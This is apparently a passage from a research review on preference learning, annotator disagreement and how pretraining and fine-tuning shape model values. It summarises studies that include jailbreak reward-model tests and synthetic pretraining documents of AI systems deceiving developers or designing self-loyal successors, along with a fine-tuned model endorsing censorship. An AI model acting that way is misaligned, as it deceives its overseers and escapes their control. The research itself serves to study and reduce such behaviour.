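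Letting annotators write their own prompts can add to the confusion. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like highly technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices can't separate the effect of the topic from the experts' own taste for technical detail. Separating the two requires overlap, the statistical term for having some experts judge answers to ordinary questions and some laypeople judge answers to specialist ones.

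Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much overlap matters on HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged one half of the data for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The two halves also contain different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that each half has judgments by both standards, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the standard matched the kind of prompt. They trained three reward models, each of which was given the standard behind every label. When the standard and prompt type always matched in training, every model scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose as they included more mismatched cases in training.

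A developer has the same problem if the old annotators labeled crisis messages and the new ones labeled messages about everyday stress. Recording who wrote each label isn't enough to predict how the new group would label a crisis message. Having both groups label the same few hundred prompts would help more than collecting many more labels on separate prompts.

A change in the answers annotators choose between can also be mistaken for a change in their preferences. An annotator who wants a spiritual reply to news of a death can't show this if both candidates are secular. If a newer model produces a spiritual reply, the labels will shift even though the annotator still wants the same thing.

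### How much do groups differ?

PRISM was the first large dataset to link ratings of chatbot answers to detailed profiles of the people who gave them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered many toward values and controversy. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Bhatia and colleagues later used this data to build V-PRISM, a test set for values.

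The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall order, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of only 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People still disagreed when they raised the same subject. One cluster of near-identical prompts about whether God exists included seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

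Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples of US participants, let each sample pick its highest-rated model, and measured how much other people liked that model. Samples of only men made worse choices for the US population than representative samples did. Samples of only white participants made slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white. No model was the first choice of a majority. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, US participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

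PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and most prompts have only one rater, so it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between topics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

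Before collecting their dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample from each country. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. The answers differed along two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country the typical preference was near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell on each side of both scales. The 21 models they tested varied much less than the people did. The models' English answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

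This similarity limits what annotators can reveal. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way contained at least one that expressed traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They then used each kind of set to train models toward each of the four values. Models trained with the ordinary candidates beat the originals about half the time, as they would by chance, while those trained with the diverse candidates won roughly 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the test shows that a training signal was present, but not how people would rate the models. Still, groups may seem to agree in an old dataset only because its candidates were too similar.

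*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from survey answers instead of ratings. It sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey and used language models to turn their answers into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs. For five of the countries, a simple classifier could guess a respondent's country from the original survey answers 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. People within each country can still vary widely, because the classifier used all of a person's answers at once. Many small differences between countries can together identify where someone lives, even when the populations overlap heavily on each question.

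A country label is a poor substitute for knowing a person's own values. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier evidence that individual annotators often differ more than demographic groups do. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) surveyed 959 Americans about 19 values and selected 152 of their profiles. A model given only the values relevant to a question matched the person's priorities better than one given their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. They chose the profiles to be as different as possible, so the advantage may be smaller for typical users.

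Older datasets rarely record which groups their annotators belong to. *MixDPO* (2026), which studies differences in how strongly people prefer an answer, treats HH-RLHF as a relatively uniform comparison case because it records no groups. But its annotators may still disagree, and its two labeling standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, often conflict.

### Learning a range of rewards

If no one recorded who wrote each label, a developer can still try to detect that the labels conflict. Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward of answer $a$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

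$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices in the data. A second version, called categorical, divides the reward scale into steps and learns a probability for each step.

A wide curve is meant to show that hidden context matters for that answer. The model can't learn the width from one pair of answers, so it needs comparisons with many others. In the anxiety example, the pooled 73% requires the fraction inside $\Phi$ to be about 0.61, which could come from a gap of 0.61 with a combined spread of 1 or a gap of 6.1 with a combined spread of 10. The formula also treats the two rewards as independent, although a reviewer who dislikes refusals will often like practical help.

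To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\text{Var}[\mu_a]}{\text{Var}[\mu_a]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in reward that the text of the answers explains, and the rest is due to hidden context. On HH-RLHF, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Combining the labels lowered $r^2$ in both versions, but the values differ so much between versions that a developer should only compare values from the same one.

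The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical DPL, average reward | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
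| Categorical DPL, cautious reward | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious reward is the 1st percentile of each answer's range, so it marks down any answer that might be very bad by some standard. The improvement came from this caution, since learning the range did not help by itself: DPL's average reward was higher for the harmful answer more often than the standard model's was. Caution suits jailbreaks, where one of the two standards is safety. With two groups of reviewers, the same rule would mark down answers they disagree about, including the practical advice that most of the new group wanted. DPL can flag a disputed answer for a developer to investigate, but it can't identify the groups or show whether they differ by age, country or date.

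### Separate and conditional policies

If the records show which group each person belongs to, a developer can train a separate model for each group. Agarwal and colleagues did this with DPO for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, then compared each model's answers with an independent study of national cultures. The average error fell by 15.7% for Japan, 27.7% for India, and amounts in between for the other countries. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4–6.3%. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the new models' answers as more typical of their country 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant.

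The models still differed from each other much less than the countries did. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, while SFT on the same data preserved 30%. Agarwal and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that preference optimization reduces diversity. The benchmark is also limited because its national profiles come from surveys of middle managers.

Separate models also split the data. In the anxiety example, the new group's 100 labels all concern one comparison, which is enough to estimate the group's preference. If they were spread over 100 prompts, each prompt would have only one label, and a model trained on them alone would learn little. A conditional model avoids this by taking the group as an extra input. Its reward is $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ identifies the group, so it can learn a gap of 1.39 for one group and −2.20 for the other between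 the same two answers, while learning about language and anxiety from both groups' labels.

How the model uses $c$ affects its accuracy. In a test on HH-RLHF, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that a model with a shared body and a separate output for each standard did much better on mismatched cases than one that simply received the standard as an extra input. Accuracy improved again when they added another network to predict the standard from the shared body and penalized the model whenever the prediction succeeded. This discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut.

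For legacy data, $c$ could be the date or the version of the guidelines. The developer would train on all the data and deploy the model with $c$ set to its newest value. Old labels would improve the shared parts of the model without determining its current norms, provided the data from the two periods overlap enough for the model to separate the two.

### Training on opposed preferences together

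Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, apply the conditional approach to demonstrations. Their method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), takes two demonstrations for the same situation, each with a description of the preference behind it. One might recommend a risky career move to someone who enjoys risk, and the other a safe move to someone who avoids it. The loss adds the two together:

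$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFT}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\lambda_+\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p^+)-\lambda_-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p^-)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the opposed preferences, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the matching answers, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each side counts. This is the ordinary SFT loss with a description added to the prompt. PFT is distinctive because both sides of a conflict contribute to the same update. If a model learned from them one after the other, the first update would change the weights that the second starts from, so the result would depend on the order.

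Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 4,652 dilemmas about risk, competition, patience and intuition. They trained models on about 1,000 examples and measured how often each model, when told a preference, picked a matching option. The figures are averages over both sides:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| SFT on one side | 60.3% | 64.5% | 79.3% |
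| SFT on both sides | 79.6% | 59.8% | 86.6% |
| DPO on both sides | 75.9% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| PFT | 85.1% | 75.0% | 88.9% |

Training on one side alone lowered accuracy on the other. With the smallest model, accuracy rose from 48% to 85% on the trained side but fell from 64% to 35% on the opposite side. With PFT, accuracy on the two sides reached 88% and 82%.

Most of this benefit comes from including both sides, and less of it from PFT. On the two larger models, PFT beat the next best method by under two points. The paper's highest figure, 96.67%, comes from Llama on a second dataset, where plain SFT on both sides got the same score. The abstract gives a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users, but the results list that figure as the smallest model's raw score on a harder version of the test.

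The dilemmas are also cleaner than real legacy data. Each one has two labeled sides, and human checkers agreed with over 98% of the labels. With an old dataset, the developer would first have to work out which preference each demonstration expressed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PFT doesn't follow preferences as they change over time. The method trains a model to act on either of two norms when told which one applies, so whoever writes the prompt must choose the norm.

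### When one rule must hold for everyone

A critic could say that all these methods avoid the hard cases, where different people need a common answer. People can have different assistants for cooking or career advice, but an assistant needs default behavior before it knows anything about the user, and some requests affect people outside the conversation. Agarwal and colleagues met this problem with gender equality. Matching some countries more closely would have required answers that favor unequal rights to work, and their training changed the models very little on this dimension. They suggest that existing safety norms may have limited the change, and they leave open whether a faithful model should give such answers at all.

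The best reply is that separate estimates are still useful when the final rule is shared, because they let the developer see and choose how to combine the groups. Pooling makes that choice by accident. In the anxiety example, four reasonable rules split evenly between the two answers:

| How to combine the groups | Support for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 73% | A |
| Groups count by their share of users, with the new group at 30% | 59% | A |
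| Both groups count equally | 45% | B |
| Favor the answer with more support in its less satisfied group | 10%, against 20% for B | B |

The last three calculations all require knowing which group supplied each label. The estimates can also help identify a compromise. If 60% of each group would accept an answer that gives a helpline and one simple exercise, that answer beats both A and B under the last rule.

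This answers only part of the objection. The estimates show who loses under each rule, but not which rule is fair or which questions need a common answer. Groups disagree about that too, so someone has to decide. In August 2025, OpenAI described asking more than 1,000 people worldwide about its models' default behavior and using their views to revise its Model Spec, the written policy for its models. The company adopted some changes, deferred others, and set some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Participants could influence the shared rules, but OpenAI made the final decision.

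A shared rule also doesn't require uniform data. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024), native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labeled each as global or local. A request for a way to commit suicide is global because it is harmful anywhere. A question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated is local because it takes local knowledge to understand fully. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

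Aakanksha and colleagues found that training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. Global examples also helped with local harms, though less. Local data can therefore strengthen a rule that applies everywhere. But all the training aimed to reduce harmful answers, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. The experiment did not include two groups who disagreed about whether the same answer was harmful.

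## How strongly does the pretraining corpus resist later training?

Most of a language model's old data is its pretraining corpus. The corpus mixes writing from many decades, and nobody chose its norms. A developer who has decided that a new norm should prevail still has to train it into a model that already fits this text.

Later training can fail in two ways. The model may be slow to learn the new behavior, or it may learn it easily and then lose it during further training. People call both problems resistance, but slow learning calls for more or better data, while relapse calls for testing after every later change.

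### The model as a compressor

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training can return an aligned model close to its pretraining behavior, even if alignment used far more data.

They treat the model as a text compressor, a program that saves space by giving likely passages short codes. The ideal code for a passage with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long, so a passage with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Apart from the unit, this length is the loss that training minimizes, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

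The theory describes training in four steps:

1. Write every text as a string of zeros and ones, and arrange the strings in a tree whose branches carry the probability of each continuation.
2. Cut the tree off at some depth, because a finite model can't keep track of every long text. A larger model gets a deeper tree.
3. Give each remaining path the shortest code that its probability allows.
4. If there are several datasets, average their probabilities, weighted by size.

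The last step gives large datasets their power. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining corpus, $D_2$ a much smaller alignment dataset and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new examples. Ji and colleagues derive that, as $D_3$ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The fit to the small dataset changes about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the large one. SmolLM3's earlier training used about 300 times as many tokens as all its later training, so $k$ would be about 300.

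Suppose 90% of 9,900 old answers about anxiety are refusals, compared with 10% of 100 newer ones. A model that fits the pooled answers refuses 89.2% of the time. Adding ten more refusals to the pool and refitting raises the average loss on the newer answers by about 0.0009 and lowers it on the old ones by about 0.000009. These changes have a ratio of roughly 99 to 1, the same as the ratio of the dataset sizes.

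The example differs from the theorem on one point, Ji and colleagues' conclusion that the fit to both datasets gets worse. A model that fits the pooled data perfectly already has the lowest possible total loss, so a tiny change to the model barely changes that total, and a worse fit to one dataset means a better fit to the other. Ji and colleagues reach a different answer because their proof drops a term about as large as the result.

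The sensitivity then works in both directions, so further training can reinforce the small dataset's effect as easily as erase it. Ten more helpful answers would improve the fit to the newer data nearly 100 times as much as they would harm the fit to the old.

Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force runs through both, and the stiffer spring stretches less:

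$$F \propto |D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the dataset's corresponds to how far the spring stretches.

The spring analogy is limited because a model doesn't pull back by itself. It changes only when someone trains it again, and the direction of the change depends on the new data. The theorem also assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the later stages usually leave out the pretraining text. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT largely sets the values a model expresses. If dataset size alone decided the outcome, a ratio of 300 to 1 would leave little trace of fine-tuning.

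The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts account for a large share of the total. Ji and colleagues call this choice of distribution the main limitation of their theory.

### Can a model return more easily than it can advance?

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, trained a model on them in turn, and saved a copy, or checkpoint, after each part. The checkpoints then answered new prompts. The researchers measured a forward step by training checkpoint 1 on checkpoint 2's answers, and a backward step by training checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's answers. They took a lower training loss as a sign of an easier step.

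For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward. Going backward was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. But ten of the gaps were below 0.01, and in the closest case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The results have no error bars.

The consistency is still striking, but it doesn't show that the corpus is responsible. Every comparison is between two fine-tuned checkpoints, and none uses the pretrained model. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If answers became more varied as fine-tuning went on, later answers would be harder to learn even without any pull toward the corpus.

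In the rebound test, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They used a classifier to measure how often the models continued a review positively. They also ran a parallel test with safe and unsafe answers.

Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of negative training and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training. The decline later slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models were nearing their pretraining behavior.

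Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell more steeply and then leveled off more. More pretraining had a similar effect in TinyLlama, a small open model, at checkpoints taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. A further comparison at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens gave the same result. The effect also appeared when the opposing training used DPO, and in a 72-billion-parameter model on the film reviews.

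If the trend continued, the much larger models of 2026 would be even easier to push back. That is a long extrapolation, because all the experiments except the 72-billion-parameter check used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may also simply learn faster from any new data, including data that opposes their earlier training.

The models learned to write positive reviews well, so rebound also doesn't mean they were unable to learn. Their high scores left room for a large drop. A developer with the same problem could train the new norm into a model without much trouble, but would have to protect that norm from later data that contradicts it.

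Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training on negative reviews before positive ones, and again saw a rebound. They interpret this as support for elasticity. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that training on one contrast makes a model easier to move along it in either direction. Further training on unrelated material could help distinguish them, because an elastic model should drift back toward its pretraining behavior, while the simpler explanation doesn't predict a return.

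### Changing what the corpus says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a test of this kind as part of a larger experiment. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens of data that differed in its text about AI. One version used ordinary web text, and another left out most text about AI. The rest added synthetic documents in which AI systems either behaved well in high-stakes situations or misbehaved, for example by deceiving their developers. When spread throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

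The researchers tested the models with scenarios that offered one aligned action and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. All the models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and DPO, on about 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action when the prompt told them they were an AI:

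| Text about AI in the corpus | Before SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behavior added at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good behavior added at the end | 1% | 14% |

Much of the corpus's influence survived post-training. Before post-training, the model with good examples throughout was 36 points better than the one trained on ordinary text, and afterward it was 29 points better. It was also better on 1,503 questions from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write the synthetic documents. A prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered both rates, to 9% and 34%.

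The quantity of text mattered less than the elasticity theory implies. Adding synthetic documents throughout pretraining took about 5.5 billion tokens. Adding them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens took 0.5 billion and changed the base model more. The theorem has no term for the order of the data, so it can't account for this difference. This is encouraging for a developer with an outdated corpus, because a small amount of well-chosen text late in pretraining can achieve much of what rebuilding the whole corpus would.

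Bad material in the corpus does not always make the final model worse. The model with bad examples throughout started at 51% but fell to 27%, well below the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to represent bad behavior early may make a model easier to train away from it. The same kind of material left the final model worse when it came late, and the researchers cannot fully explain the difference.

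They then continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models broadly kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training and did not return to their pretraining levels. This is evidence against a general tendency to revert to behavior learned from the pretraining corpus, at least during unrelated training of this kind. It does not contradict the film-review experiment, where the later data directly opposed the earlier data.

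The study has several weaknesses. The researchers trained each version only once because pretraining is expensive, so the table may include some chance variation. The models also only chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by an AI, so post-training aimed at the tested behavior might have erased more of the difference.

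### Biases that follow the base model

Changing a corpus and pretraining again is expensive. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning at lower cost by using two existing pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model separately on Tulu-2 and Flan, the two models' instruction datasets, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

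They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. In a test for anchoring, for example, a model chooses how much to allocate for some purpose. A second version of the question first mentions a figure, such as 74%, that should not affect the answer. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1. Each fine-tuned model gets a list of 32 scores, and they asked whether these lists were more alike among models with the same pretraining or the same instruction data.

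The fine-tuned models separated better when grouped by pretrained model than by instruction data. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. With separate scores for each test scenario, the respective figures were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. The pattern also appeared in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B models that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT.

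Even 0.104 is a weak separation, which means many biases varied within each group. "Pretraining" here also covers more than the corpus, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and may limit how far fine-tuning can change a model.

Fine-tuning still had large effects. One of the 32 biases is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible. OLMo's score for this bias went from 0.04 to −0.32 in its original fine-tuning, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the models still shifted in the direction associated with their base model. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of the bias, although the bias barely showed before fine-tuning.

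Neither instruction dataset was meant to correct these biases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer could remove them by trying. It shows only what ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place. An old norm is similarly likely to persist where the new data doesn't address it.

### Models trained only on old text

The most direct test of an outdated corpus would start with a model trained on no modern text. Several such models now exist, the largest of which is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

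Two small demonstrations confirm that, without later tuning, models trained on old text reproduce the attitudes of their sources. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on nineteenth-century text associates "progress" with "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model associates it with "improvement" and "machine". In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), two models trained on Polish text from before 1918 continued a period headline about Jews in Galicia, and one produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. Given a neutral opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice instead.

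Developers need to know how much of this they can change with modern feedback. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then trained it with DPO on its own answers, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finished with SFT on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. During the DPO stage, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

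Training on feedback introduced modern habits. For example, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie wrote in listicles afterward. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found the tuned talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. The tuning may not be the cause, because talkie's corpus probably contains more text from the later decades it covers.

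Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared what the language model talkie could recall before and after tuning. They asked it about 719 events from before its cutoff and required both the right year and another correct detail. The base model succeeded on 2.9% and the tuned model on 34.5%. Neither met this standard for any later event. Most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and tuning made it available in answers.

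Neither report compares talkie's values before and after tuning. Levine and colleagues warn that it can still produce offensive answers because it reflects the culture of its sources. The judge rewarded following instructions, so the training wasn't meant to modernize talkie's norms. Talkie therefore shows that modern feedback can quickly change how a model answers, but not how far it can change the model's moral views.

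A proper test is possible because Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on web text. Researchers could give both models the same new preferences about, say, married women's right to work, and question them before and after each stage. They could then add unrelated training to see whether either model returns to its earlier answers. Questions on subjects the preferences did not cover, such as the punishment of children, would show how far the change had spread.

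Unlike most developers, people who build historical models worry that later training will change the model too much. Luo and colleagues feared that even a little modern instruction data would alter the language and behavior of their model, TypewriterLM, whose corpus ends in 1913. They tuned one version on only 1,030 examples, nearly all with answers restricted to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. That was enough for it to win 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on answers from a modern model. They also warn that modern social values could have leaked into the corpus unnoticed, since detecting them requires eliciting particular answers from the model and judging those answers. An experiment on outdated norms would need to check for this leakage before concluding that tuning caused a change.

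### How small datasets can change so much

Tice and colleagues also found strong evidence that fine-tuning can overpower the corpus. They used LoRA to train four of their models, which had different pretraining, on single-subject datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four models became broadly misaligned. After training on the risky financial advice, the model whose pretraining included examples of AI behaving well recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

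No version of the corpus gave consistent protection. The model that started with the lowest rate of misalignment was as vulnerable as the others, although the effects of the same pretraining had persisted through training on millions of ordinary conversations and hundreds of thousands of preference pairs.

These findings are compatible if pretraining gives a model a range of possible behaviors and later training changes which of them it uses. The corpus contains both careful and reckless advice, so a model can switch from one to the other without learning either from scratch. Evidence from models' internal representations fits this explanation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five kinds of moral concern already had separate representations after pretraining, and that post-training altered them selectively.

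The formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty shows why a behavior's rarity in the corpus need not be decisive. In the anxiety example, where the reference model helped 1% of the time, help needed a reward lead of about 4.6 times $\beta$. If the reference model helps only once in a million answers, which is 10,000 times less often, the required lead only triples, to about 13.8 times $\beta$.

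Finding the rare answer is a bigger obstacle. A model that helps once in a million attempts will almost never produce a helpful answer for reviewers to reward. New demonstrations can supply such answers, as can preference pairs written by people or other models. An outdated corpus should resist later training most at this step, because the model may be unable to produce answers that follow a norm the corpus's writers had never imagined. A modern web corpus usually contains both the old norm and the new one, which makes the change easier.

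The anxiety assistant is in this easier position because the web has plenty of practical advice about anxiety, and a fairly small set of new preferences could get the model to give it. The same preferences may have little effect on its answers about grief or eating disorders if none of the examples mention them, and later fine-tuning on cautious medical answers could bring the refusals back. The developer should test those subjects too, and repeat the tests after any further training.

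## Can preference training change values set by supervised fine-tuning?

SFT adds a second set of old data after the pretraining corpus. If the demonstrations express outdated values, preference optimization has to shift a model that has just learned to imitate them. *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this problem. It tracked models' opinions through SFT and preference training and concluded that SFT sets most of a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them. This holds for the datasets developers commonly use, but the paper's appendix and several results from 2026 show that later training can change values a great deal.

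### Tracking a model's opinions

Bhatia and colleagues built their test set, V-PRISM, from PRISM conversations on 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They had GPT-4o reword informal messages as questions. The set has 550 questions, 50 on each topic. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 checks, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge.

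For each topic, they averaged the judgments into three probabilities. If a model's probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50 during a training stage, its drift is 0.20. They also recorded how far into the stage the change occurred.

The experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Each pretrained model went through SFT on one of two public datasets. One training set had about 256,000 examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The other had about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

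Both datasets lean in a particular direction, though nobody designed them to teach opinions. On the 11 topics, 72% of the sampled WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they attribute to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers. A developer who uses WildChat today is therefore also training on refusals from a much older model.

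The models quickly took on the leanings of their SFT data. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of SFT. Stopping SFT early may therefore still leave a model with most of the old values.

### What ordinary preference data changed

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO trains the model until the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

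The opinions on abortion of a Llama model trained on WildChat barely moved under any of the three methods, though DPO changed them slightly more than the others did. Bhatia and colleagues' description of the overall effect as "minimal to no value drifts" is too strong for some of their results. Their summary of three further topics includes shifts of up to 27 points, about 70% as large as the 38-point shift during SFT. In the abstract, they conclude more cautiously that preference optimization "rarely re-aligns" values.

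Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a small value gap in the datasets, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. For example, if both answers to a question about anxiety refuse to help and reviewers prefer the politer one, the model learns to refuse politely. When the researchers compared the stances within each pair, most differences were very small. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

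Training settings could also explain part of the result. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 40 times lower for PPO and SimPO than for SFT. Smaller updates would leave more of the old values in place whatever the data contained. This doesn't explain the DPO result, because DPO used half the learning rate of SFT for a similar number of updates. The small shifts under DPO are therefore the best evidence that the data was responsible.

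### What happened when the value gap was wide

To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt clearly disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. In one version of the dataset, the labels always favored the supporting answer, and in the other, the opposing answer. The text was identical in both versions, so any difference in results had to come from the labels.

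The appendix gives the results for each topic. The table below averages them, showing how many points the favored stance gained:

| SFT model | Labels favor | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Opposition | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Opposition | 1 | 23 | 0 |
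| Alpaca (model unclear) | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Alpaca (model unclear) | Opposition | 36 | 27 | 2 |

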